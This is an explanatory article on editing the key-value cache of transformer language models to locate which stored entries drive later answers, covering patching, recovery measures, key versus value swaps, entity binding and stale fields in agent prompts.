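# Editing a language model's stored keys and values to find out what later tokens read

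## What the cache stores and what an edit to it can show

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the software stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each past token at each attention layer. This store is called the key-value cache, or cache, and the key and value of one token at one layer form an entry. Later tokens can access earlier ones only through these entries. A researcher who changes an entry therefore changes the information available to later tokens without changing the visible text. Experiments that make such changes look for the past states that drive a later answer, and some ask the model whether it can report the change.

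### From prompt to cache

The model processes all of a prompt's tokens in one pass, called the prefill, and fills the cache. Each token starts as a vector of fixed length, and each layer in a stack adds something to it. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-small, which *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses as a reference case, the vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

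A layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. It scores the current token's query against the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

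Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A causal mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. Experimenters can hide stored entries the same way, which differs from overwriting them with zeros.

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own query. In many recent models, a group of query heads shares one key and value, so the cache holds one key and one value per group for each token. In GPT-2-small, every head has its own key and value of 64 numbers each. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the cache stores 18,432 numbers per token.

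Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, a system for repairing caches after a prompt has changed, write the two stored vectors as

K = R(p) · W_K · h

V = W_V · h

where h is the residual stream that enters the layer at that token, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices. R(p) is a rotation that depends on the token's position p. It turns the key's coordinates, two at a time, through angles that grow with p. Queries get the same treatment, and as a result the score between a query and a key depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on their absolute places in the text. This is rotary position embedding. Values have no rotation, so only the key needs correcting if someone moves an entry to another position.

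Above the first layer, h already contains whatever attention has brought in from earlier tokens, so the cache entry for a full stop can hold information about the sentence before it. Yang and colleagues point out that if somebody changes a word in the middle of a prompt, the cached entries for the unchanged words after it still depend on the old word.

Queries don't need to be stored, because each is used only once, for its own token, while the keys and values are used again for every later token. Pakniyat proves that the stored keys and values, together with a new token, determine the next output exactly as a fresh pass over the whole text would. Appending a token changes no vector at any earlier position, because the mask gives later positions zero weight and all other steps act on one position at a time. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, compared the caches of prompts that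 differed in one field and found, as expected, a deviation of exactly 0.0 in the part before that field.

### Which entries an edit can reach

Suppose a model has two layers and its prompt has three tokens, "Order", "shipped" and a full stop. During prefill, an experimenter alters the residual stream of "shipped" before layer 1. Both cache entries for "shipped", one per layer, change because the model computes them from the altered vector. The full stop's layer-1 entry does not change, because the model computes it from the full stop's own starting vector. But in layer 1 the full stop attends to "shipped", which carries some of the change into the full stop's residual stream and so changes its layer-2 entry. The entries for "Order" do not change.

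An edit made between the two layers changes fewer stored entries, and an edit made directly to a stored entry after prefill leaves all the others unchanged.

| Edit | "shipped", layer 1 | "shipped", layer 2 | Full stop, layer 1 | Full stop, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream of "shipped" before layer 1, during prefill | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Residual stream of "shipped" between layers 1 and 2, during prefill | same | changes | same | same |
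| Stored layer-1 entry of "shipped", after prefill | changes | same | same | same |

An edit to the cached keys and values can affect only tokens that the model processes afterward. The model produces the first token of the answer from the last token of the prompt, which has passed through every layer by the end of prefill. An edit made after prefill therefore can't change that first token, unless the experimenter holds back the end of the prompt and processes it after the edit.

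Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, compare a one-time edit to the cache with the more common practice of adding a vector to the residual stream at every generation step. The repeated addition affects the remaining layers and later tokens, and its effects can build up. They argue that a cache edit avoids this build-up because stored entries no longer pass through the network. This is true of entries already in the cache, but a new token that reads the edited entry at one layer carries the effect through its later layers, where it also changes the keys and values that token stores.

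*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) shows that this second path can have the larger effect. In the study, one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions using a cache from another version. At three layers, the experimenters separately replaced the local cache and the vector arriving from the layers below, and replacing the vector made more difference at all three. Correcting the cache in the upper layers alone may therefore not restore the original answer, because the change has already reached them from the layers below.

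### Same text, different cache

An edit during prefill can affect later output in two ways. It can change stored entries, or it can change the first word of the answer, so the model continues from different text. Huang (2026) writes in the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that an edit can act through the cache only if the edited part can affect a key or value that later steps will use. To isolate this effect, experimenters keep the text identical in the runs with and without the edit.

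In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers numbered from 0, to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." It answered 17. They then raised the activation of a single MLP neuron in layer 29, at the last position before the answer, and the reply became 15. Both replies begin with the token 1. They switched the edit off before the model processed that 1, so from there on the two runs had the same weights, the same visible text and no active intervention. The difference that made one run continue with 7 and the other with 5 therefore had to be in the cache.

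The edit took effect in the MLP of layer 29, which runs after that layer's attention, so the cache entries for layers 0 to 29 already existed. Only the entries for layers 30 to 35, at one position, could differ, and the saved tensors confirmed this.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to arithmetic in Gemma4-12B-it. They edited the residual stream at layer 43 of 48, in 13 directions that the output layer does not use to choose the digit being written. For pairs of results with the same first digit, they replaced one result's coordinates in those directions with the other's. The first digit stayed the same, and the next digit matched the inserted result in 77.6% of cases. When the model wrote that next digit, the first digit was supplied and the edit was no longer applied, so the difference must have come through cache entries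 above the edited layer.

Once two runs differ only in their caches, experimenters can copy entries from one, the donor, into the other, the recipient. This is called cache patching. When Huang and Liu replaced all the entries in layers 30 to 35 that the neuron edit had affected, the recipient reproduced the donor's probabilities and continuation exactly. If the cache and the next token determine the output, a recipient that holds the donor's whole cache must behave as the donor does. The full swap, which they call an "architectural positive control", therefore checks the code, since a failure would have meant that some entry was missing or in the wrong place. As further checks, they replaced entries with identical copies and swapped entries at the preceding position, which the edit could not reach, and neither changed the output.

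Only a partial swap can locate anything, and what it can locate depends on which run supplies the replacement entries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a guide to copying internal states between runs, gives the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Swapping states between them can show where the model handles the difference between the two people. It will miss any component that represents only that the answer should be a country, because that component is in the same state in both runs. A partial swap also mixes entries from two runs, and Huang and Liu caution that they did not test whether such mixtures ever arise naturally.

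### Measuring a partial swap

Experimenters commonly measure the result as a margin, the log probability of one candidate answer minus that of another, expressed in nats when the logarithms are natural. In the unedited run, after the shared 1, the margin of 7 over 5 was +0.390 nats, so 7 was about 1.48 times as likely as 5. In the edited run, the margin was −0.030 nats, so 5 was slightly more likely.

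Huang and Liu then copied only the edited entries of layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run. The margin fell to +0.104. Recovery expresses this as a share of the difference between the two runs:

recovery = (patched margin − recipient margin) / (donor margin − recipient margin)

= (0.104 − 0.390) / (−0.030 − 0.390) ≈ 0.68

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference. Two of the six layers accounted for about 68% of the effect, but the model still answered 17 because the margin had not crossed zero. The reverse patch, which put unedited entries into the edited run, also recovered about 68%, and it changed the answer from 15 back to 17. The edited run had started only 0.030 nats from a tie. If only changed answers had been counted, the entries would have appeared to matter in one direction but not the other.

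The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion in other ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. Their ratio for the weight of the subject's last token was 4.33 when they measured effects in probability, and 1.22 when they used the difference between two logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. That difference equals the margin, since the normalising term cancels, but it ignores every other candidate. The neuron edit that turned 17 into 15 also raised the margin of 17 over 23 by 0.403 nats, even though the probability of 17 among the thirty candidates fell from 0.60 to 0.49, because the probability of 23 fell proportionally further.

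### Present, used, sufficient

Experiments on the cache support three different claims about an entry. The weakest is that information is present in it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as an order's status, from the stored vectors. Li used probes to decode both a field's raw content and the model's conclusion from it at the same tokens, but notes that the probes could not be used to determine which of the two the answer depended on.

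To claim that the model uses the information, one has to take it away and see the behaviour change. To claim that the entry suffices, one has to put the information into a run that lacks it and see the behaviour appear. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, define a measure for each. Let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c with the state in question set to z. Input c₁ normally shows the behaviour and has the state z₁; input c₀ does not, and has z₀. Averaging over many pairs,

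installation = [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]

removal = [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)] / [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]

Installation measures sufficiency, which for a single pair of runs is the recovery defined above, and removal measures use. Che and Li add a second test of use: they disturb the model at one point, restore the state at a later point, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. They take the larger result from the two tests of use.

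All of these tests set the state to values that occur on natural inputs. Adding a large vector gives weaker evidence. Che and Li show this with a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is more active for people and films unfamiliar to the model. Pushing the feature far beyond its normal range made the model decline to answer, but values within that range had hardly any effect.

Whether an entry is sufficient for a behaviour and whether the model uses it are separate questions, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two logic gates. If two entries hold the same fact and either is enough for the answer (an OR gate), installing one produces the behaviour, but removing one changes nothing because the other remains. If the answer needs both entries (an AND gate), removing either breaks it and installing only one has no effect. Che and Li found both patterns in real models when they tested a direction that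 separates known from unknown names. Installing the direction had a strong effect and removing it a weak one in Llama 3.1 8B, while removal had the stronger effect in Gemma 2 2B.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) expresses the same point algebraically. In its model, each carrier of information contributes its activation times a fixed weight. Patching a carrier shifts the outcome by the weight times the difference between the donor's activation and the recipient's, while ablating (removing) it subtracts the weight times the recipient's activation. Neither quantity limits the other. Deleting a carrier that was inactive in the recipient has no effect, but replacing it with the donor's version can have a large one. With several redundant carriers, recovery can exceed 1.

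Removal can also understate a component's contribution, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for what is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% was still visible, but taking it for the component's full contribution would have underestimated that contribution by a factor of about three.

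## Swapping stored entries between two runs

When an edit has left two runs with different caches, an experimenter can copy entries between them in either direction. A transfer means copying entries from the edited run into the unedited one to see whether the edited behaviour appears. A rescue means copying unedited entries into the edited run to see whether the original behaviour returns. Huang and Liu did both with the neuron edit that changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15. They then narrowed the swaps to separate one group of layers from another, keys from values, and one attention head from the rest of its layer.

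### The edit and the two caches

Huang and Liu raised the neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04. They had set the size of this step in advance, at a quarter of the typical difference between the neuron's activation on requests for a number from 1 to 30 and its activation on requests for a number from 1 to 35. The step was also small relative to the layer's output, since its contribution was typically about 5% of the length of the MLP's whole output vector. The model still answered 17 with seven eighths of the step, but answered 15 with the full step.

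The edit could affect only the entries of layers 30 to 35 at the last position before the answer, so the experimenters swapped some or all of these between the two runs. They then had the model process the 1 that both runs had written and generate the rest of the reply, including the second digit, itself.

In another experiment, Huang and Liu compared an edit that changes the cache with one that cannot. They made a large change to a neuron in layer 28 at the position before the answer, which altered the entries of the layers above. In a second run, they changed a neuron in layer 35, the last layer. That layer's MLP runs after the model has computed every key and value at that position. Both edits made the model begin its answer with 2 instead of 1, but the layer-28 edit led to 27 and the layer-35 edit to 24. With a second wording of the prompt, the answers were 27 and 23. After the layer-35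 edit, the model continued from an unaltered cache, which explains how two edits that produce the same first digit can lead to different numbers. However, the layer-28 edit's contribution was more than twice the length of the whole MLP output, and only two of the four prompts they tried gave usable replies.

### Why a rescue changed the answer and a transfer did not

The full swap reproduced the other run exactly. The experimenters also swapped layers two at a time (30–31, 32–33 and 34–35). Swapping layers 32–33 had the largest effect, with a recovery of about 68%, and swapping each of the other two pairs had a smaller effect.

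In rescue, each of the three pairs was enough to bring back 17, but in transfer, none of them produced 15. The margins of 7 over 5 explain this apparent contradiction, because the edited run's margin starts much closer to zero than the unedited run's.

| Direction | Starting margin | Share of the difference needed to reach zero | Margin after swapping layers 32–33 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
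| Transfer into the unedited run | +0.390 | 93% | +0.104 | 17, unchanged |
| Rescue of the edited run | −0.030 | 7% | +0.257 | 15 becomes 17 |

Any group of entries carrying between 7% and 93% of the difference will therefore restore 17 and fail to transfer 15. All three pairs fall within that range, though their contributions differ.

### Keys alone and values alone

Huang and Liu also swapped keys and values separately in layers 32–33, because keys affect the attention weights and values supply what a later token receives. Swapping only the values moved the margin by about 54% of the difference between the runs, and swapping only the keys moved it by about 14%.

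Values would count as dominant if swapping them alone produced at least 80% of the effect of swapping keys and values together. This threshold was set before the experiment. The measured ratio was 0.79 to 0.80, which missed the threshold in at least one direction. Keys made a smaller but not negligible contribution.

The two shares add up to 68%, the same as the joint swap. This need not happen, and the arithmetic of a single attention head shows why. Suppose that a later token gives weight a to the swapped position, whose value is v, and let r be the weighted average of the values at all other positions. The head's output is

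output = a·v + (1 − a)·r

Now let the donor's key change the weight from a to a′, and let the donor's value be v′. For a fixed query, changing one key rescales the weights of all other positions by the same factor, so r stays as it was. The three swaps change the output by

key only: (a′ − a)(v − r)

value only: a(v′ − v)

both: (a′ − a)(v − r) + a(v′ − v) + (a′ − a)(v′ − v)

Swapping the key and value together has an effect beyond the sum of the two separate swaps, equal to the product of the change in weight and the change in value. Suppose these are single numbers, with a = 0.2, a′ = 0.4, v = 0, v′ = 1 and r = 0. Swapping only the key has no effect, because it gives more weight to a value that equals r. Swapping only the value adds 0.2 to the output. Swapping both adds 0.4, and half of that depends on both changes being present. The lack of effect from the key swap alone therefore doesn't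 show that the key carries no information.

The product is small when the donor and recipient are close to each other, which may be why the shares nearly added up after such a small edit. Even if the product were zero in every head, the shares might not add up. Swapping a key in layer 32 changes what the later token passes to layer 33, and so changes the query it uses to read the next entry. The MLPs above then transform the combined result, and their response to two changes together can differ from the sum of their responses to each one. For these reasons, Huang and Liu do not treat the key share as pure routing or the value share as pure content.

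### Other evidence on the two roles

In *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, Diaz (2025) swapped keys between cartridges, which are short caches that stand in for a long document and are trained rather than filled from text. Training adjusts the keys and values directly, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the model answers questions about the document roughly as it would with the full text in context. Diaz trained one cartridge on medical records and another on an unrelated text, then replaced the medical cartridge's keys with the other's and left its values unchanged. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions about the records, with five options per question.

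| Model | Correct with own keys | Correct with the other cartridge's keys | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 57 | 40 |

Diaz concludes that the keys act as routers that different tasks can share, while the values hold most of the compressed document. The totals fall only modestly, but the last column shows that the swap changed which questions the models answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 76 questions correctly with its own keys, and after the swap it got only 34 of those right. If the two sets of correct answers had been unrelated, about 26 would have overlapped by chance. The overlap is statistically significant in all three models, so the values did carry usable information, but many answers depended on which keys were paired with the values.

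The mild drop also has a simpler explanation. Both cartridges started from the same encyclopedia article on gradients, and training rotated the values far more than the keys, often ten times as much. The donor's keys were therefore already similar to the recipient's, so swapping them would do little no matter how important keys are. The same caution applies to the 14% figure for keys in Qwen3-4B, which describes how one neuron edit spread through the cache.

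Compression studies give indirect evidence, since they measure how much of a key or value a model can lose. In *Unlocking the Address Book*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on stored keys and values. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few patterns in a large learned dictionary. Here the vectors had 128 numbers and the dictionary had 4,096 patterns. In layer 30 of Yi-6B, eight patterns rebuilt keys with a cosine similarity of over 0.84 to the originals (1 means the same direction). Values in the same layer reached only 0.658 with eight patterns and 0.767 with sixteen. Values in layer 2 were much easier to rebuild, reaching 0.862 with eight patterns, so the gap between keys and values is specific to deeper layers.

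Ma and colleagues interpret this as a division between sparse keys that route attention and dense values that carry content. When they ran Yi-6B with the eight-pattern version at layer 16, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 5.149, slightly better than the original 5.245. They suggest that the discarded part was noise. However, they trained the autoencoders on text from WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on the same collection, which may account for some of the gain. The number of patterns needed to describe a vector also doesn't measure its effect on an answer, because a dense value may contain much that no later token uses.

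Cui and Xu (2025), in *Homogeneous Keys, Heterogeneous Values*, found that neighbouring tokens' keys receive similar attention weights, while their values differ distinctly. This fits the idea that values hold more token-specific information than keys do.

*EchoKV* (2026) reports results in the opposite direction for another compression method, which stores part of the cache and predicts the rest from similar entries in the same layer and in other layers. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, the method worked well when it predicted the values and kept the true keys, but performance dropped sharply as the storage budget shrank when it predicted the keys and kept the true values. Keys can therefore be hard to predict from related entries even when a few patterns describe them well, and errors in them can greatly reduce performance. Together, the studies support the view that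 keys and values play different roles, but they do not establish which matters more in general.

### From the changed values to the second digit

A changed value affects the answer only when an attention head reads it. To find out which heads read the edited values, Huang and Liu started with the edited run, restored the unedited values in layers 32–33, and recorded the attention heads' outputs while the model processed the shared 1. Then they went back to the fully edited run and, without changing its cache, replaced the outputs of selected heads with the recorded ones. This shows what happens if only those heads behave as though the values in layers 32–33 were unedited.

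Layer 33 contributed more than layer 32. Layer 33 has 32 query heads, and an estimate from saved vectors had singled out head 26 before the test. Copying in that head's output alone moved the margin from −0.030 to +0.123 and restored the answer 17. This shift was about 82% of the effect of all the layer's heads together, and 36% of the original difference between the two runs. Copying in the outputs of the other 31 heads also restored 17 but moved the margin only to +0.004, so the answer alone again would not have distinguished a large contribution from a small one.

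The control for this test was weak. Copying in head 0 changed the margin by less than 0.0001 nats, but the change to that head's output was only about 4% as large as the change to head 26's. Another head changed as much as head 26 might have affected the margin more. Head 26 also shares its stored keys and values with other heads, and the experimenters did not test all of those individually.

By the end of the network, head 26 had moved the margin between 7 and 5 by 0.153 nats, and the other 31 heads together had moved it by 0.034. The size of what they added to the residual stream does not explain this difference, because the two additions had almost the same length, 1.739 and 1.733. Passed directly to the output layer, they would also have favoured 7 over 5 by nearly the same amount, 0.022 and 0.023 nats.

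Huang and Liu traced the gap to the MLPs of layers 34 and 35. They repeated both replacements while holding these MLPs' outputs at their values from the edited run, so that the MLPs could not respond to the replacement. The gap between the two effects fell from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats. They also used saved vectors to work out what would have happened with only one MLP held fixed, but generated no text for those two cases.

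| MLP outputs held fixed | Effect of head 26 (nats) | Effect of the other 31 heads (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
| Layer 34 only | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Layer 35 only | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| Both | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0025 |

Holding the layer 34 MLP fixed weakened the effect of head 26 and strengthened that of the other heads. So this MLP's response depends on what the attention heads have added, and it is not simply an amplifier.

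A recovery of 68% for layers 32–33 reflects both those cache entries and everything that processes them afterward. The same change in an entry can have a larger or smaller effect if the later layers respond differently, as they may on another prompt. On a second prompt, holding both MLPs fixed changed the gap from +0.045 to −0.010 nats, so the other heads came out slightly ahead of head 26.

### One prompt near a tie

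Huang and Liu chose their main prompt because an edit changed its answer. They had tried several edits on 18 similar prompts, and only one combination of edit and prompt changed the most likely number. On that prompt, the complete answers 17 and 15 were already only 0.390 nats apart. The median margin across the 18 prompts was 19.8 nats, and every other prompt had a margin of at least 3 nats.

The neuron's influence was more general than the switch. The same edit lowered the margin of 17 over 15 on all 18 prompts, but by only 0.284 nats on average, which is too little to overturn a lead of 20 nats. An edit of matched size to another neuron in layer 29 raised the margin on all 18, so the direction of the effect depended on which neuron was edited and not just on disturbing the layer.

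A test of the heads on new wording used the request "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive," with the neuron and head chosen beforehand. The step was 5% larger than before. The edit lowered the margin of 7 over 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, about 3% of the distance to zero. Replacing head 26's output still moved the margin in the expected direction, by about 0.10 nats. Every answer remained 17.

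On the original prompt, the same 5% increase in the step changed one of the outcomes. In a run with unedited values, the experimenters replaced the outputs of all the layer-33 heads with those from the edited run. The margin ended at +0.014 nats with the original step, so the model answered 17, and at −0.005 nats with the larger step, so it answered 15. A difference of 0.019 nats would not change the answer on most prompts.

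They then wrote twelve more wordings and kept only those on which the unedited model answered 17, which left one. On eight of the others the model gave a different number, 15 in five cases, and on the remaining three it reached the length limit without choosing. On the wording they kept, holding the two MLPs fixed reduced the gap between head 26 and the other heads from 0.147 to 0.010 nats, much as before, and the answer again stayed at 17. They did not edit the other eleven wordings, so one in twelve is not a success rate.

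The later MLPs played a role on three prompts, though in somewhat different ways. The shares for layers 32–33, for keys and for values come from a single prompt, with one neuron edit in one model. They show that a cache can carry a decision past a word that is the same in both runs, and roughly where it did so in this case, but not that layers 32–33 or head 26 have the same role in other choices.

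### Swaps between different texts

In all of these swaps, the caches differed because of an edit. They can also differ because the text itself differs, which involves no artificial activations. Huang and Liu tested this case on eight prompts in which an earlier number was either 17 or 23. They replaced that number's keys and values across the layers with those from the other version, and fixed the first digit of the next answer at 1 or 2.

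They scored each swap by how far it moved the model's probabilities toward those of the donor run. The score is 0 if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions stays the same and 1 if it falls to zero. The cache swaps scored 0.753 and 0.903. In a separate test, they swapped only the activation of the layer-29 neuron between runs with different earlier numbers, and the scores were about 0.001. The cache entries at the earlier number carried most of its natural effect on the answer, and the neuron carried almost none, although editing the neuron could shift the answer. The two tests scored different outputs, so their figures are only loosely comparable. The score is also not the fraction of the log-odds gap that a swap closes. With two possible answers, moving the log odds from −16 to −4 closes half the gap to a donor at +8 but scores only 0.065.

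Earlier experiments on entity binding used swaps between texts. Binding is the task of keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to connect Bob with Bangkok, not Paris. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied such texts, mainly with the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

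Feng and Steinhardt replaced the residual stream entering every layer at a chosen token with the one from another text, rather than replacing cached keys and values directly. This also changes every cache entry for that token. For the tokens of the question that follows, it has the same effect as patching the cache at all layers, but it cannot separate the effect of one layer from another, or of keys from values. They also kept the activations of the remaining context tokens fixed instead of recomputing them, so the cache entries of later context tokens still reflected the original text.

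Replacing the states at the first country with those for another country made the model give the new country's capital as the first person's home, while its answer about the second person stayed the same. Replacing the states at a person's name likewise connected the new name with the old country, though this swap had to include the following token, which held some of the same information. The later context tokens still came from the original text, so the result suggests the model took the answer mainly from the tokens naming the person and the country.

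Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model matched people with countries by their positions in the text. They changed the position encoding of the stored states step by step until the two people, or the two countries, had exchanged places. The answers hardly changed, so Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the model attaches a label, which they call a binding ID, to each person and to the matching country, and answers a question by looking for the country with the same label.

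They then isolated the labels from the names. They subtracted the first country's states from the second country's and averaged the result over 500 samples, which should cancel the countries' identities and leave the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country's states and subtracting it from the second's should swap their labels. They did the same for the people.

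| Labels exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy here means agreement with the original text. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above. The last row is an extreme case of effects that are not additive. Each exchange alone reverses nearly every answer, but making both has almost no effect, because the people and countries match again. A researcher who tested only the joint exchange would have missed both labels.

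The labels also worked across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the model's own label differences, and accuracy fell to 0.30, about chance. Inserting differences taken from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for differences from the original task. They found binding IDs in all sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia models, but in one question-answering task the model connected the items in another way.

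A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), challenges the view that models find a bound item purely by the order in which the text introduces items. In tests on nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ten binding tasks, order was a reliable guide to items near the beginning or end of the context but not to those in the middle. There the models relied more on a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word bound to it, and on what the paper calls a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the item. The main experiments by Feng and Steinhardt used only two pairs, one at the beginning and one at the end, so they could not have revealed this problem.

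## Changing a stored fact while leaving later entries alone

Feng and Steinhardt could change a model's answer by replacing the stored states of a country and leaving those of later context tokens unchanged. Li made a similar edit in prompts that state a fact and a rule about it, but the model usually kept acting on the old fact. When a prompt contains both the fact and the rule, the model can work out what follows from the fact during prefill and store the result at later tokens before anyone edits the cache.

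### Four caches for one prompt

In Li's running example, an assistant may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". The status, which Li calls the field, then changes to "shipped", so the assistant should refuse. The cache also holds entries for all the text after the field, and the model computed these downstream entries while the field still read "pending". Li compared four versions of the cache.

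| Cache | Entries of the field | Entries after the field | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | old | old | 0 by definition |
| Field-only | new | old | −0.028 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Full-downstream | new | recomputed | 1.0 |
| Clean prefill | new | new | 1 by definition |

Recovery here means the switch from cancelling to refusing. The full-downstream cache reuses only the entries before the field, so its recovery has to reach 1.0, and it serves as a check on the code, like Huang and Liu's full swap. The field-only result is the informative one, because the new status was in the cache but the model behaved as if nothing had changed.

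A prompt that Li published in full has the same structure but a different field, the account's role. It opens with session details, including the role "verified_admin". Next is a binding rule that the assistant must not refund, cancel or modify anything for a "suspended_user" and must escalate the case instead. The rest of the prompt consists of thirty filler rules, a list of tools, a customer's refund request and an instruction to name the next tool call. The role takes up two of about 958 tokens. The whole rule comes after it, so the model can combine role and rule long before the end of the prompt.

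### What the later entries hold

The field-only edit combines a new field with old downstream entries. Li also tested the reverse, keeping the field and everything before it but replacing the downstream entries with those from a run that had reached the opposite conclusion. The model's decision matched the planted conclusion rather than the field, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02 in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these models, the downstream entries determined the decision in both cases.

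Those entries might contain only copies of the field. To test this, Li kept the field at "verified_admin" and changed one word of the rule, the role that triggers escalation. If the trigger is "verified_admin", the assistant must escalate, and if it is "suspended_user", the refund can go ahead. Copying the entries after the trigger from one version to the other transferred the whole change in decision (0.998 to 1.009), while copying the trigger's own entries transferred none of it (−0.007 to +0.007).

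Li infers that the downstream entries hold a conclusion. The experiment rules out a copy of the field, which was the same in both versions, but not a copy of the trigger. If those entries had held the trigger word and the last token had compared it with the field, the results would have looked the same.

Two other measurements make that less likely. Li trained a linear probe on later tokens to predict whether escalation was correct, using prompts that combined both fields with both triggers. Escalation is correct when the two words match, so neither word predicts it alone. The probe succeeded, although a linear probe can't compute a match from two separately encoded copies. Li also averaged the difference between the states of later tokens under the two conclusions, leaving out the scenario under test. Inserting the component along this direction into a run with the opposite conclusion recovered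 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.01 for a random direction. So some of what the later tokens store is a decision signal shared across scenarios. The effect was smaller in Gemma 2 9B (0.10) and Mistral 7B (0.07), and close to zero in Qwen3-8B, whose initial bias toward one action was much stronger.

Li also used the probe to estimate timing. It could detect the conclusion on a later token about a third of the way up the layers (0.31 to 0.39 of the depth in three models). The final token's answer settled only at 0.73 to 0.77, about twelve layers higher. Li measured when the answer settled with a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate states. A trained probe can pick up signals that the output layer can't yet use, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the two methods. The order still fits the idea that the model stores the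 conclusion first and the final token reads it later.

### Positions and heads that carry the decision

To find out which later entries matter, Li copied them one position at a time and ranked the positions by their effect. In the three original models, copying the top eight together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while copying eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. In the account-role prompt, the high-ranking positions include the punctuation that ends the rule and parts of the closing instruction. Li calls such positions aggregator tokens because later tokens attend heavily to them.

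The contrast was weaker in the two model families that Li added later. The top eight positions recovered 0.96 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.94 in Mistral 7B, but eight random positions recovered 0.48 and 0.53. Eight random positions can recover about half of the decision only if many positions carry the same information. Gemma and Mistral answered with a single word, "cancel" or "deny", while the earlier models chose a tool call, so the difference could come from the task as much as from the models.

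To find the attention heads that bring the conclusion to the final token, Li then copied the outputs of individual heads at that token from one run to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most influential head recovered 0.19 of the decision, the top three 0.45 and the top twelve 0.78. The top twelve recovered 0.72 to 0.82 in the other three families, and twelve random heads recovered almost nothing in any of them. The strongest head in Llama, in layer 26, gave 46% of its attention to an aggregator token. Li based these figures on twelve prompts.

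The heads that write the conclusion were harder to isolate. At the most important aggregator token, copying the outputs of the top heads recovered only 0.08 to 0.28. Li attributes this to the model writing the conclusion at many positions, so an edit at one of them misses most of it. A sparse autoencoder suggested that the conclusion is also spread across many features within a single token. One feature separated the two conclusions perfectly, but setting it to its value under the opposite conclusion changed almost nothing, and even setting thirty features together recovered only 0.54.

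In one of Li's tests, replacing the entries that carry the conclusion with entries from an opposite-conclusion run moved the decision by 0.68 to 0.82 of the full difference, depending on the model. Replacing the rest of the downstream entries moved it by 0.18 to 0.32. Li writes that the stored conclusion alone governs the decision, but in this test part of the effect came from other downstream entries.

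### How much the field itself contributes

Li's main finding is that the field's own entries drive less than 1% of the decision, but the results of changing only those entries vary a good deal more than this figure suggests.

| Task | Model | Field-only recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule to a field | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.028 |
| Applying a rule to a field | Gemma 2 9B | 0.005 |
| Applying a rule to a field | Mistral 7B | 0.137 |
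| Lookup in two steps | Three models | −0.012 to 0.006 |
| Rule in conversational wording | Three models | −0.012 to 0.054 |
| Nearly verbatim lookup | Three models | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Field inside a transplanted skill | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.05 |
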